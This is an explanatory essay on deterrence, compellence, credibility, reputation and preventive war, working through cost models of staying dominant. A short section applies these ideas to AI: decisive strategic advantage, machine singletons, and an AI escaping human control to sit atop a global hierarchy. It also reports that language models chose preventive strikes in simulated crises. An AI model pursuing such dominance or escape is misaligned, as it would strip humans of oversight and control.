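# Credible Deterrence and the Cost of Staying Dominant

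## Threats, bargaining and what dominance costs

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by threatening a penalty if they do. Landlords, tax offices, police forces and nuclear-armed states all rely on it. The American economist Thomas Schelling shaped much of the modern subject in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he described deterrence theory as a theory of the "skillful nonuse" of military forces.

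Deterrence matters a great deal to a dominant power, meaning a party that would very probably win any fight. It might be a state, a ruler or an AI system. To stay dominant, it has to keep force ready and may occasionally have to use it. The theory suggests that a power whose threats some people doubt could easily put more resources into force than one everyone fears, because people who doubt a threat tend to test it, and responding to each test takes resources.

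### What goes into a threat

Suppose the owner of a small private car park puts up a sign that says "We tow cars without a permit." The sign is a deterrent threat, and its targets, the weaker parties being threatened, are drivers looking for somewhere to park. If the threat works, the drivers go elsewhere and the owner doesn't have to tow any cars.

Now suppose a car without a permit is already parked in one of the bays. Getting its driver to move it calls for compellence, which means using a threat to make someone do something or stop what they are already doing. The word comes from Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. To deter a driver from parking, the owner can set up the threat and wait, but to compel one to leave, the owner has to act first and set a deadline, since the driver could otherwise agree to move the car and leave it there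 for days. Compellent demands are also vaguer than deterrent ones. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far.

Schelling also uses an example with cars. If I park across your road, you have to decide whether to collide, and you will probably decide against it. To frighten me out of the way, you have to drive so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash, which is much harder to arrange. A dominant power that only wants to keep what it has therefore has an easier job than one that keeps wanting more.

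Credibility is the degree to which others believe that someone would carry out a threat or promise. It is a problem because carrying out a threat usually hurts the party that made it. If an owner threatens to tow parked cars, for example, each tow costs money and brings an unpleasant conversation, so on any particular evening the owner might prefer to let a car stay, and drivers can work this out. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, gives the general rule that a threat is costly if it fails and a promise is costly if it succeeds. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so its only cost is that of being in a position to make it.

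Enforcement is the act of towing, as distinct from the ability to tow. The last ingredient, assurance, is the easiest to forget. It is the promise, explicit or implied, that whoever complies will not be punished or face further demands. Schelling argues that every coercive threat needs one, since a threat is meant to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands "and if you stop, I won't". If the truck also towed cars with permits, drivers would have no reason to buy one.

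Under deterrence, the target can usually see that the assurance is being kept, as permit holders do when they find their cars where they left them each evening. Under compellence the assurance is harder to believe, because a target that gives up one mile has no proof that the next demand won't be for a second. Libraries and tax offices have the same problem when they try to recover old books or unpaid taxes, which is why they offer amnesties. Among armed states a missing assurance can be dangerous, because an enemy convinced that an attack is coming anyway has a strong reason to strike first.

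### The cost of dominance per period

A dominant power pays for its position in three ways. It keeps force ready, at a cost K per period. It monitors its targets, at a cost M. And it punishes: if it does so q times per period on average, and each punishment costs it e, that adds q times e. The total is

C = K + M + qe

K and M together are the standing cost, which the power pays even in a period when it punishes nobody.

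The car park owner pays $20 a day to keep a tow truck on call and $10 a day for an attendant to check permits. Each tow costs $200, including the time spent dealing with the angry driver. The owner might tow a car every other day if many drivers doubt the sign, but one every hundred days might be enough if almost all of them believe it.

| Tows per day (q) | Standing cost (K + M) | Enforcement (q × e) | Total |
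|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The feared owner spends about a quarter of what the doubted owner spends, though both have the same truck and attendant. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever punishing is expensive compared with staying ready to punish.

The saving runs out quickly, though. Once q is down to 0.01, enforcement costs 0.2 a day, so even perfect credibility would save only 0.2 more. The other 3 is standing cost, which a more believable threat doesn't reduce. Suppose the owner could pay an extra 3 a day for a bigger and more alarming truck. If this brought q from 0.5 down to 0.01, the total would fall from 13 to 6.2. If q were already 0.01, almost all of the extra 3 would be wasted.

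Even perfect credibility would probably not bring q to zero. Schelling lists several ways a threat can fail even when the party making it fully intends to carry it out. That party may have misjudged what the target wants or failed to communicate the threat, or the target may be unable to comply. In the car park, a driver might rather lose the car for a day than miss a flight, might not have seen the sign, or might have a dead engine. This is a reason to prefer moderate threats. If a threat were certain to work, its size would hardly matter, because nobody would ever suffer the consequences. Since it might fail, the party making it does better with the smallest punishment that still deters.

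The formula also counts punishments rather than violations, so a low q can mean two things. Perhaps nobody parks without a permit, or perhaps many people do and the attendant doesn't penalize them. In the second case, the owner has low costs but doesn't control the car park. Low enforcement costs are therefore evidence of successful dominance only if violations are also rare.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

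When states fight, both sides suffer, though the car park example may make e look like the owner's problem alone. If both would be better off with the same result and no war, it is odd that they ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, made this the central question about war, and a very small model can show why. The notation here comes from Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

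Two states, A and B, are dividing a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting also destroys a share d of the prize, whoever wins. So war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These add up to 1 − d, while a peaceful division keeps the full 1, so peace leaves an extra d to share. A prefers peace if it gets more than p(1 − d), and B prefers peace if A gets less than p(1 − d) + d. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever A's share is between those two numbers, a range of width d.

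If A is dominant, with p = 0.95, and fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, war is worth 0.855 to A and 0.045 to B. Any deal that gives A between 0.855 and 0.955 leaves both better off than a war would. In Powell's version, B makes a single offer of exactly 0.855. A accepts, and B keeps 0.145, more than three times what it would expect from war. If A makes the offer instead, it can take very nearly 0.955. Neither case involves any fighting. The peace is hardly fair, since A gets most of the prize only because it would probably win a war. But A's force shapes the whole settlement without A using any of it, which is how dominance would work if it took few resources to maintain.

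In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. The result assumes only that there is some true probability of victory, that the players do not enjoy gambling, and that they can divide the prize finely enough.

Several familiar explanations of war do not solve this puzzle. One is that leaders fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. They probably often do, but a deal that gave them the same gains would have spared them the losses. Another is that states live in anarchy, with no world police force to stop them from fighting. That explains why they can fight but, as Fearon points out, not why they would choose to when a less destructive deal is available.

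There are two standard answers. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve. If both players in the $100 game are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each gains by seeming stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Powell describes the resulting dilemma as a trade-off between risk and return. A bigger offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the side making it, so the best offer usually carries some chance of rejection.

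The other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and no court can enforce it. This matters most during a shift in power, when each side's chance of winning changes over time. A state that expects to become relatively weaker may start a preventive war, attacking now because it cannot trust a rival that will soon be strong enough to break its promises. Powell also works out how large and fast the shift must be to cause war.

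Fearon considers a third answer, that some prizes cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing because people can usually make side payments or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems too.

For a power that has long been dominant, commitment seems to be the more serious problem. Secrets about strength tend to come out once fighting starts. Yet Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides presumably knew each other rather well. A power that has been dominant for decades is unlikely to be hiding its strength, but others may still be unable to rely on what it will do next year.

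The simple model has a cost of fighting, d, but nothing that corresponds to K or M, so peace costs nothing. Powell observes that many models of war share this gap, and that a state may prefer fighting if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to get rid of it.

### The same question about AI

Discussions of AI usually describe a dominant power using one of two terms. A decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all rivals combined. The holder might use such a lead to build a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent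 machine could be a singleton.

Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever once formed, and that a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions while being almost undetectable in daily life. That comes close to self-enforcing dominance, which lasts because no one gains by challenging it, so that force is almost never used. Such dominance would depend on others knowing about the power behind it. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, separates capabilities that still work once revealed, where the threat alone may be enough, from those that work only as a surprise. A secret drone swarm deters nobody, so its owner has to use it to gain anything from it.

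It is far from certain that AI could give anyone such a lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to below a disastrous level, which is technically demanding when rivals have nuclear weapons. Fearon also doubts that AI would cancel nuclear deterrence, and expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report Fearon's doubts but take the possibility of such a lead seriously. They argue that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy, and that if its AI escaped human control, the AI might end up at the top of that hierarchy.

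The optimistic view is that a dominant power would need to use very little force, because everyone would believe its threats. Some object that power keeps shifting, and that whoever expects to lose ground has a reason to fight now, whatever the other side promises. Others argue that overwhelming power undermines assurance, because obeying is unsafe when the dominant party can punish those who obey as easily as those who don't.

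## The case that a believed threat is seldom carried out

The argument that dominance can be cheap starts from Schelling's observation that promises cost money when they work, while threats cost money when they fail. The difference grows with the number of targets. A shopkeeper who offered a hundred local teenagers $5 a week each to stop shoplifting would spend $500 a week if they all accepted. A threat to call the police could deter all hundred at no extra cost, provided they all believed it.

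But the argument has to explain why targets would believe a threat that is unpleasant to carry out. Because one shopkeeper can't chase a hundred teenagers at once, it also has to explain why targets don't all test the threat on the same day.

### Threats that hurt the party making them

Some threats are credible on their own. Schelling remarks that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had sat up all night checking whether it was the right policy. Threats are harder to make credible when the threatener would rather not carry them out, as with the car park owner's threat to tow.

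Schelling's solution is commitment, which means visibly giving up the freedom to back down. He explains it with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this and can wait, so insisting on $16,000 won't work. The buyer gains by making one of his own options worse. He makes a binding bet with somebody else, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would walk away.

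The shopkeeper could do something similar by hiring a security firm that prosecutes every thief and takes no instructions from its clients. Schelling's example is insurance companies, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than private drivers can because they have a reputation to protect in later accidents.

The most dramatic case was West Berlin, where about 7,000 American troops were stationed in the 1960s, or 12,000 counting their allies. They could not have beaten the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that would have made it impossible for the United States to let the matter drop. That left the Soviet Union with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. Schelling thought the garrison made West Berlin one of the most impregnable military outposts of modern times.

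But the commitment was precise only about the western sector of the city and vague about the city as a whole. This let Western governments decide, when the Wall went up, that their obligation did not require force. The target of a threat will look for any loophole that the threatener might be glad to use, and Schelling suspects that the Soviet side had predicted the West would use this one.

A power can also make only so many credible commitments. If Congress passed a solemn resolution about every small territory it wanted the Soviet Union to leave alone, Schelling says, it would "cheapen the currency". A power can also end up with commitments it doesn't want. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the mainland, where evacuating them under attack would have been very hard. That committed him to defending the island, and more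 or less committed the United States too, though its government might have preferred to have no stake there.

A long-standing objection to this way of thinking concerns the game of Chicken, which strategists often used to model a nuclear crisis. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each would rather swerve than crash. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* argues that peace is not stable in this game, because a driver who expects the other to swerve does best by driving straight on. Rational players would therefore not keep up mutual restraint. The objection seems strongest between rough equals. A dominant power usually loses much less by punishing than its target does, so it is rarely playing Chicken. For example, a car park owner who tows a car only has to pay for the truck and put up with some shouting.

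### Punishment has to depend on behavior

The economist Roger Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, turns the need for assurance into a rule. The deterrent value of a threat is proportional to

P(punishment after a provocation) − P(punishment without one)

Suppose a power punishes 90% of violators but also, through carelessness or malice, 80% of those who obey. The difference between the two rates is 0.1. A gentler power that punishes 30% of violators and nobody else has a difference of 0.3, so it deters three times as well with far fewer punishments. If the penalty is 10, violating adds 1 to a target's expected losses under the harsh power and 3 under the gentler one.

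This is why Myerson disagrees with people who praise unpredictability in foreign policy. The time and place of a military response should probably be a surprise, so that the enemy can't prepare. But its size and what would trigger it should be as clear as possible. A power that hints at war without saying what would start one mostly frightens its own allies, who may then look for protection elsewhere.

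Some behavior that looks unpredictable depends closely on what the other side does. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, they would burn and Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Khrushchev sounded unhinged, but he had specified exactly which act would bring the rockets. Myerson allows that seeming not to care about the harm a war would do can help, as a sort of rational craziness.

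Schelling did find a use for chance, in cases where the only punishment available is far too big. Suppose a target gains 1 by violating and loses 9 if the power punishes it. Call the chance of punishment π. The target prefers to comply if

(1 − π) × 1 − π × 9 < 0

which means that any π above 0.1 is enough. Now suppose that compliance is worth 1 to the power and that punishing costs it 20. Suppose too that one time in ten the target violates regardless, perhaps because the threat never reached it. If the power always punishes violations, it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it would do better to make no threat at all. If it punishes with a probability of 0.11, it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.11 × 20 = 0.68. The threat deters the same targets, and the power carries out about a ninth as many punishments.

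This doesn't really conflict with Myerson's rule, because the target knows the odds of punishment and knows they fall to zero if it complies. Chance serves only to reduce the expected punishment when no milder penalty is available, so a power with a good range of mild penalties doesn't need to use it.

Splitting a threat into steps also makes it smaller. Cutting off all aid to a country over a misuse of funds would hurt both sides so much that the country may not believe the threat. A small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it anyway, a few such cuts will convince it without much harm to either side.

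Myerson thinks weak countries have more trouble proving they would fight, while strong countries have more trouble proving they would hold back. If he is right, a dominant power should worry more about whether others believe its assurances than whether they believe its threats.

### A reputation for being tough

Punishing a challenger as a lesson to others, even when it takes little effort, makes sense only if they learn from it. *The Chain Store Paradox*, by the economist Reinhard Selten (1974), describes a game in which it is surprisingly hard to justify assuming that they will.

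A chain has shops in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain can either share the market or start a price war, which hurts them both. The chain does best if the rival stays away. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

But in the twentieth and last town, the chain has no later rival to deter, so it will share the market. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't frighten the last rival, who already knows this, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so every rival opens a shop and the chain never fights. Selten found this mismatch between theory and plausible behavior disturbing, and thought explaining it might take a theory of limited rationality.

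If the logic were sound for dominant powers, their threats would do little to deter rivals. One way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that the line of rivals never ends. The unraveling then has no last town to start from, and a chain that always fights can be in equilibrium, though so can many other patterns of behavior. Two papers from 1982 offered a more interesting solution. One of them, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), kept Selten's finite line of rivals but made them slightly unsure about the chain's payoffs.

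Suppose there is a 1% chance that the chain is "tough", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing. An ordinary chain would rather share in any single town, but it would fight one price war if that kept out one later rival. Each rival gains 0.5 if the chain shares and loses 0.5 if it fights, so a rival stays away if it thinks a fight is more likely than not.

In the last town, only a tough chain would fight, so the last rival stays away only if it thinks the chance that the chain is tough is above 1/2.

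In the second-to-last town, an ordinary chain has a reason to bluff. Fighting may scare off the last rival, while sharing would reveal that it isn't tough. It can't bluff every time, because then the last rival would learn nothing from a fight. In equilibrium, the chain bluffs just often enough that a fight raises the last rival's estimate of the chance that the chain is tough to exactly 1/2. Half of all fights must then come from tough chains, so the total chance of a fight is twice the chance that the chain is tough. The second-to-last rival stays away if that total is above 1/2, so a chance of toughness above 1/4 is enough to deter it.

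Each step back halves the figure again, to 1/8, 1/16 and so on. A 1% chance of toughness is more than 1/128, so it deters any rival with at least six others behind it. Out of twenty rivals, the first fourteen stay away without a price war, and only the last six might enter. With a hundred towns, the first ninety-four rivals would stay away.

So the chain may not have to fight even early on. A small chance that it is the kind of chain that would fight deters rivals for most of the game, and adding more rivals adds towns where no rival enters without adding fights. For a dominant power, the enforcement cost per target would shrink towards zero as the number of targets grew.

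If a rival does test the chain early on, fighting can be worth the money because it keeps later rivals away. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) made this argument in *Predation and Reputation*, in response to economists who thought that price wars against new rivals were irrational because they cost too much and seldom drove the rival out.

The reputation argument implies that a hegemon could be quite violent for a while as it proves its strength. Myerson notes that a government in this position may use force over a minor provocation because other countries are watching. Deterrence also weakens near the end, as it does in the chain store's last few towns, so a power that people expect to be gone in a few years already deters less. The results also depend on what people are unsure about. If the chain can sometimes bind itself to fight but rivals may misread whether it has done so, Selten's paradox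 can return in full.

### How more capacity can mean less punishment

In the chain-store game, rivals come one at a time. Real targets can all misbehave at once, and even a feared power may then have too few trucks, police officers or soldiers to respond to them all.

The public policy scholar Mark Kleiman used a classroom to illustrate the problem in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In a quiet class, a child who throws a spitball gets the teacher's full attention, and the others learn not to try it. In a rowdy class, the teacher is busy breaking up a fight, so the spitball goes unpunished and the children learn that they can get away with almost anything. The children and the teacher could be the same in both cases, and a few accidents in the first minutes of the lesson might decide whether the class turns out quiet or rowdy.

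Suppose ten drivers without permits each gain 5 by parking in the car park, and a tow costs a driver 10. The owner has one truck, which can tow one car a day, and picks the car at random.

| Other drivers parking without a permit | Chance of a tow | Expected loss | Net gain from parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | −5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1 | 4 |

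A driver stays away if they expect to be alone and parks if they expect at least two others to park. So the car park has two stable states, empty and full, with a tipping point between them. If the drivers arrive one after another and can see who is already there, it fills up, with ten violations and one tow every day. The first driver parks because the second will follow, the second because the third will, and so on.

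If the owner has four trucks and all ten cars are parked, each driver's expected loss rises to 4, which is still less than 5. The car park stays full, and the owner tows four cars a day. With six trucks, the expected loss is at least 6 however many drivers park, so nobody parks and the owner tows no cars. The number of tows therefore rises with the number of trucks until drivers stop parking, and then falls to zero.

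This is the central result of Kleiman and Kilmer's *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). If the targets are deterrable enough, making punishment for a violation more likely can reduce the total amount of punishment, because it moves the system from a state with many violations to one with few. The extra capacity may only be needed temporarily. The owner could hire five more trucks for a week and then send them back, because one truck is enough to keep an empty car park empty as long as no driver expects two others to turn up.

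In an earlier report, *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), Kleiman reached a similar conclusion without assuming any limit on capacity. Suppose a person gains X from a violation. The authorities detect it with probability D and then impose a penalty S, so the expected penalty is D × S. If the expected penalty is less than X, the person violates every time, and raising it while it stays below X only increases the amount of punishment. Once it is greater than X, the person never violates, so there is nothing to punish. Kleiman calls greater strictness "futile and expensive" until it works perfectly, at which point it costs nothing except the monitoring.

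When drivers differ in how much they gain from parking, the drop is gradual rather than sudden. Suppose ten drivers gain 1 through 10 respectively, the owner has plenty of trucks, and each driver parks only if the gain is greater than the expected penalty.

| Expected penalty | Drivers who park | Total punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
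| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Kleiman calls this shape an inverted U. Very mild and very severe regimes both punish little, and moderate ones punish the most. Under the mild regime the car park is full of violators, so of the two extremes only the severe one deters violations.

Kleiman admits that there is no formal reason why real behavior has to follow the inverted U. It does so only if people respond more strongly to a given percentage increase in the penalty when the penalty is already high. Behavioral psychologists have observed this pattern in the laboratory, but that is weak evidence about street crime and even weaker evidence about empires.

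A power that gets tougher will punish more before it punishes less, because people take time to notice that enforcement has changed. A policy that would eventually bring peace could look like a disaster in its first year, and a government that judges by early results might abandon it just before punishments would have begun to fall.

The United States may be an example of a country that increased punishment without deterring enough crime for punishment to fall again. Its prisons and jails held about 300,000 people in the mid-1970s and more than two million by the time of Kleiman's report, yet crime was still about twice as common as in the 1950s and early 1960s. Kleiman blames the way the country punished. Most offenses went undetected or drew trivial penalties, while a few offenders received very long sentences, almost at random and long after the crime. That might frighten perfectly rational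 criminals, but it mostly doesn't frighten impulsive and badly informed ones, and Kleiman thinks swift, predictable penalties usually work better on them than severe ones. The American figures fit his account, but they can't show that the country could have reached the point where punishment falls.

Deterrence also depends on the risk people perceive, which may differ from the real risk. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) reviews the research on perceived risk and finds that deterrence works, though less well than people often think. States can also miss or disbelieve each other's threats. In 1950 China tried to warn the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. As Schelling tells it, the Americans either missed the message or didn't believe it. The threat was sincere, and China had to carry it out.

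### Punishing in an announced order

The car park owner with one truck can avoid the cost of hiring five more by putting up a list of the ten drivers, numbered from 1 to 10, with a note that if several of them park without permits, the truck will take the car of whoever is highest on the list.

Driver 1 is now certain to be towed if they park. Parking is worth 5 − 10 = −5 to them whatever the others do, so driver 1 stays away. Driver 2 can work out that, with driver 1 gone, they are the highest on the list and would certainly be towed, so they stay away too. The remaining drivers reason the same way, so nobody parks and the truck tows no one.

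| | Violations per day | Tows per day |
|---|---|---|
| One truck, random choice | 10 | 1 |
| Six trucks, random choice | 0 | 0 |
| One truck, announced order | 0 | 0 |

The drivers, the truck and the penalty are the same in the top and bottom rows, and only the announcement differs. Here, announcing a random choice fills the car park, even though many people would probably say that choosing at random is fairer.

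The example extends a two-person game from Kleiman's post on The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob can each comply at a cost of $10 or risk a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one of them. If the authorities choose at random between violators, both violate. If they announce that they would punish Al before Bob, both comply. Kleiman points out that the list could in theory be any length, because there won't be a first violator if nobody wants to be one.

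Real offenders do not reason this carefully, so Kleiman and Kilmer also tested the idea in computer simulations. The *Crime - punishment simulator* by samil, a program based on Kleiman's later book, shows how such a simulation works. Each probationer starts with some chance of breaking the rules, which rises every time he gets away with it and falls every time he is punished. The probation officer can punish no more than eight people a week.

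Suppose forty people on probation break the rules in the same week, and their officer can punish only eight. If the officer picks eight at random, the other thirty-two learn that they can get away with it. If the officer instead watches one small group and punishes every violation in it, that group soon starts to comply, which frees up sanctions for a second group, then a third. Kleiman and Kilmer call this dynamic concentration, and found that it could bring about compliance with less punishment than random enforcement, especially if warnings came first. Some American probation and policing programs have tried versions of it in practice.

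A believed threat appeals to a dominant power because it might let it control many more targets than it could fight at once, as long as no target wants to be the one it fights. But this relies on some strong assumptions.

The targets have to know the order and believe it. If driver 1 never reads the list and parks as usual, the truck uses its one tow of the day on that car, and the other nine can park without penalty. The owner also has to notice violations. If the attendant catches driver 1 less than half the time, the expected penalty is below 5 and the list no longer deters driver 1.

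A target that is willing to suffer causes even more trouble. Suppose driver 1 visits someone in the hospital next door every day and gains 12 from parking. A tow costs only 10, so driver 1 parks every day and ties up the truck, and the other nine drivers then park too. The owner could fix this by moving driver 1 to the bottom of the list. The nine above would then comply, and the truck would tow one car a day. But the owner would have to know which driver was stubborn, and a dominant power may learn which targets are willing to suffer only after it has punished one.

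The drivers could also revolt. The political scientist Huckfeldt (1989), who models coercion and compliance, points out that a state's coercive response must reach a maximum at some level of disobedience and then decline. He says this is the definition of revolution in a country without popular control. The car park reaches its maximum at one tow a day, so the drivers seem to be in a strong position. If all ten park, together they gain 50 and lose 10. If driver 1 is towed and the other nine each pay him 1, all ten come out 4 ahead. Even three drivers acting together would gain 15 and lose 10.

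But they would all have to act together, and each would have to trust the drivers higher up the list, because if driver 1 backs out, driver 2 is towed. The other nine would also have to pay driver 1, and no court would enforce that deal either. If they agree to pay afterwards, they have little reason to do so once the truck has left. If they pay in advance, driver 1 does best by keeping the 9 and leaving his car at home.

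## The case that shifting power brings force back

In the examples so far, the drivers in the car park never get stronger and the chain store's rivals never grow into chains themselves. Real targets do grow, and a dominant power can have a reason to fight one that is growing quickly, even if the target believes every threat the power makes.

### A deal that expires

Two villages, Highfield and Lowfield, share an irrigation canal whose water is worth 1 a year. If they fight, the winner takes all the water from then on, but the fighting permanently wrecks a fifth of the canal. Highfield is dominant and would win 95% of the time today. But Lowfield is building a watchtower, and when it is finished next year, Lowfield's chance of winning will rise from 5% to 45%.

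Both villages value each year's water at 95% of the year before's, so all the water, present and future, is worth 20. If Highfield attacks today, it can expect 0.95 × 0.8 × 20 = 15.2, and Lowfield can expect 0.8. The remaining 4 is lost through damage to the canal.

Both sides would do better than in a war if Highfield took 85% of the water every year, which is worth 17, and left Lowfield the other 3. But next year, with the tower standing, Lowfield could expect 0.45 × 0.8 × 20 = 7.2 from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 3. Lowfield can promise today to keep to the deal, and may mean it, but no court will enforce the promise.

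Even if Lowfield offers all of this year's water, that is worth only 1. From next year on, Lowfield can't credibly promise to accept less than 7.2, so at most 12.8 is left for Highfield, worth 12.16 today. The total is 13.16, less than the 15.2 Highfield can expect from attacking, so Highfield attacks, even though both villages would have preferred the 85% deal.

Highfield and Lowfield can end up at war without either side lying, making a mistake or wanting bloodshed. Fearon stresses that in a preventive war of this kind, the two sides can agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly. He argues that Highfield, the declining side, attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects Lowfield to attack later, as is commonly thought. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia,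 it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great influence over the price of oil.

The First World War is a more complicated case. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's army would keep growing, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there in return for peace. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing, since a weaker Austria would later have had to tolerate a more assertive Russia despite any agreement. But he doesn't think this logic caused the war by itself. Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear of decline mostly made its leaders more willing to gamble.

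The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further and held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Language models also seem to produce this reasoning readily. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played out nuclear crises, and their output referred to acting before the balance shifted in every game that involved a rising power.

Highfield has a commitment problem too. As Fearon points out, if the declining side could bind itself today to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position wouldn't weaken and it would have no need to attack now. Schelling's methods of commitment might help. But Highfield would be binding itself to fight a war it had a 45% chance of losing, and that threat is harder to believe than a threat to tow a car.

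### How big the shift has to be

Powell turned this reasoning into a general condition. Suppose a rising side (side 1) and a declining side (side 2) have to divide something worth 1 in every period.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the village example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of getting 1 in the next period | 0.95 |
| B | Value today of everything there is to divide, now and later, or 1/(1 − δ) | 20 |
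| M1(t) | What side 1 can expect if the sides fight now | 0.8 |
| M1(t+1) | What side 1 can expect if they fight in the next period | 7.2 |
| M2(t) | What side 2 can expect if they fight now | 15.2 |

Side 1 can offer everything in the current period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it can credibly offer only what is left after it takes M1(t+1) for itself. Side 2 therefore prefers to fight if

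M2(t) > 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]

Since 1 + δB is the same as B, the right-hand side is equal to B − δM1(t+1). Moving that last term to the left and subtracting M1(t) and M2(t) from both sides gives Powell's condition:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left side measures how much stronger side 1 becomes in one period. The right side is the surplus that peace saves, which is what there is to divide minus what the two sides could expect from fighting. The two sides fight when the shift is larger than the surplus. In the village example, the shift is 0.95 × 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.04 and the surplus is 4, so the villages fight. If the tower raised Lowfield's chance of winning only to 25%, the shift would be 3 and the villages could stay at peace.

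The condition gets simpler in the case of preventive war. Let p be the rising side's present chance of winning, Δ the increase it expects, and d the share of the prize that fighting destroys. Then M1(t) = p(1 − d)B, M2(t) = (1 − p)(1 − d)B and M1(t+1) = (p + Δ)(1 − d)B. Putting these into the condition and dividing by B gives

(1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d

For very patient players, δ is almost 1, and what remains is

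Δ(1 − d) > d

So war follows if the rising side's chance of winning jumps by more than d/(1 − d).

| Share destroyed by war (d) | Largest jump without war | Highest chance a rival now at 5% can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Any |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 16% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 7% |

If war would destroy at least half the prize, no shift in power is large enough to cause one. If it would destroy a fifth, the dominant power can tolerate a rival that goes from hopeless to moderately dangerous in a single period. If it would destroy only a fiftieth, the dominant power fights over a shift of about two percentage points, which a rival might gain from new radar or a decent harvest.

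This counts against the idea that more superiority always means less fighting. Suppose a dominant power develops weapons that win wars quickly and with little damage, so that d falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The power then has reason to fight over rises less than a tenth as large as before, and small rises are presumably far more common than large ones. In the cost formula C = K + M + qe, the cost of each punishment, e, falls sharply, but the number of punishments, q, may increase by more.

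Not every kind of superiority has this effect, because d includes the damage to both sides. If we split that damage into c1 for the rising side and c2 for the declining side, each as a share of the prize, then patient players fight if Δ is greater than c1 + c2. Suppose Highfield could flatten Lowfield without suffering any damage itself. Lowfield would have so much to lose that it would give up a large part of its future gains to avoid a war. The tolerable rise shrinks most when a war would do little damage to either side, as with a strike that destroys only the tower.

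Powell's condition may also make peace look easier to keep than it is, because it assumes that the rising side will later give up everything it can't secure by fighting. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the demands and leaves the other side just enough to prevent a war. Highfield can tolerate a Lowfield with a 31% chance of winning if Highfield still sets the terms next year, but if Lowfield sets them, even a rise from 5% to 7% leads to war, because Highfield would lose its share of the surplus as well as its military lead. Powell's condition therefore marks the point past which no peaceful bargain can work, but much smaller shifts in power may also lead to war.

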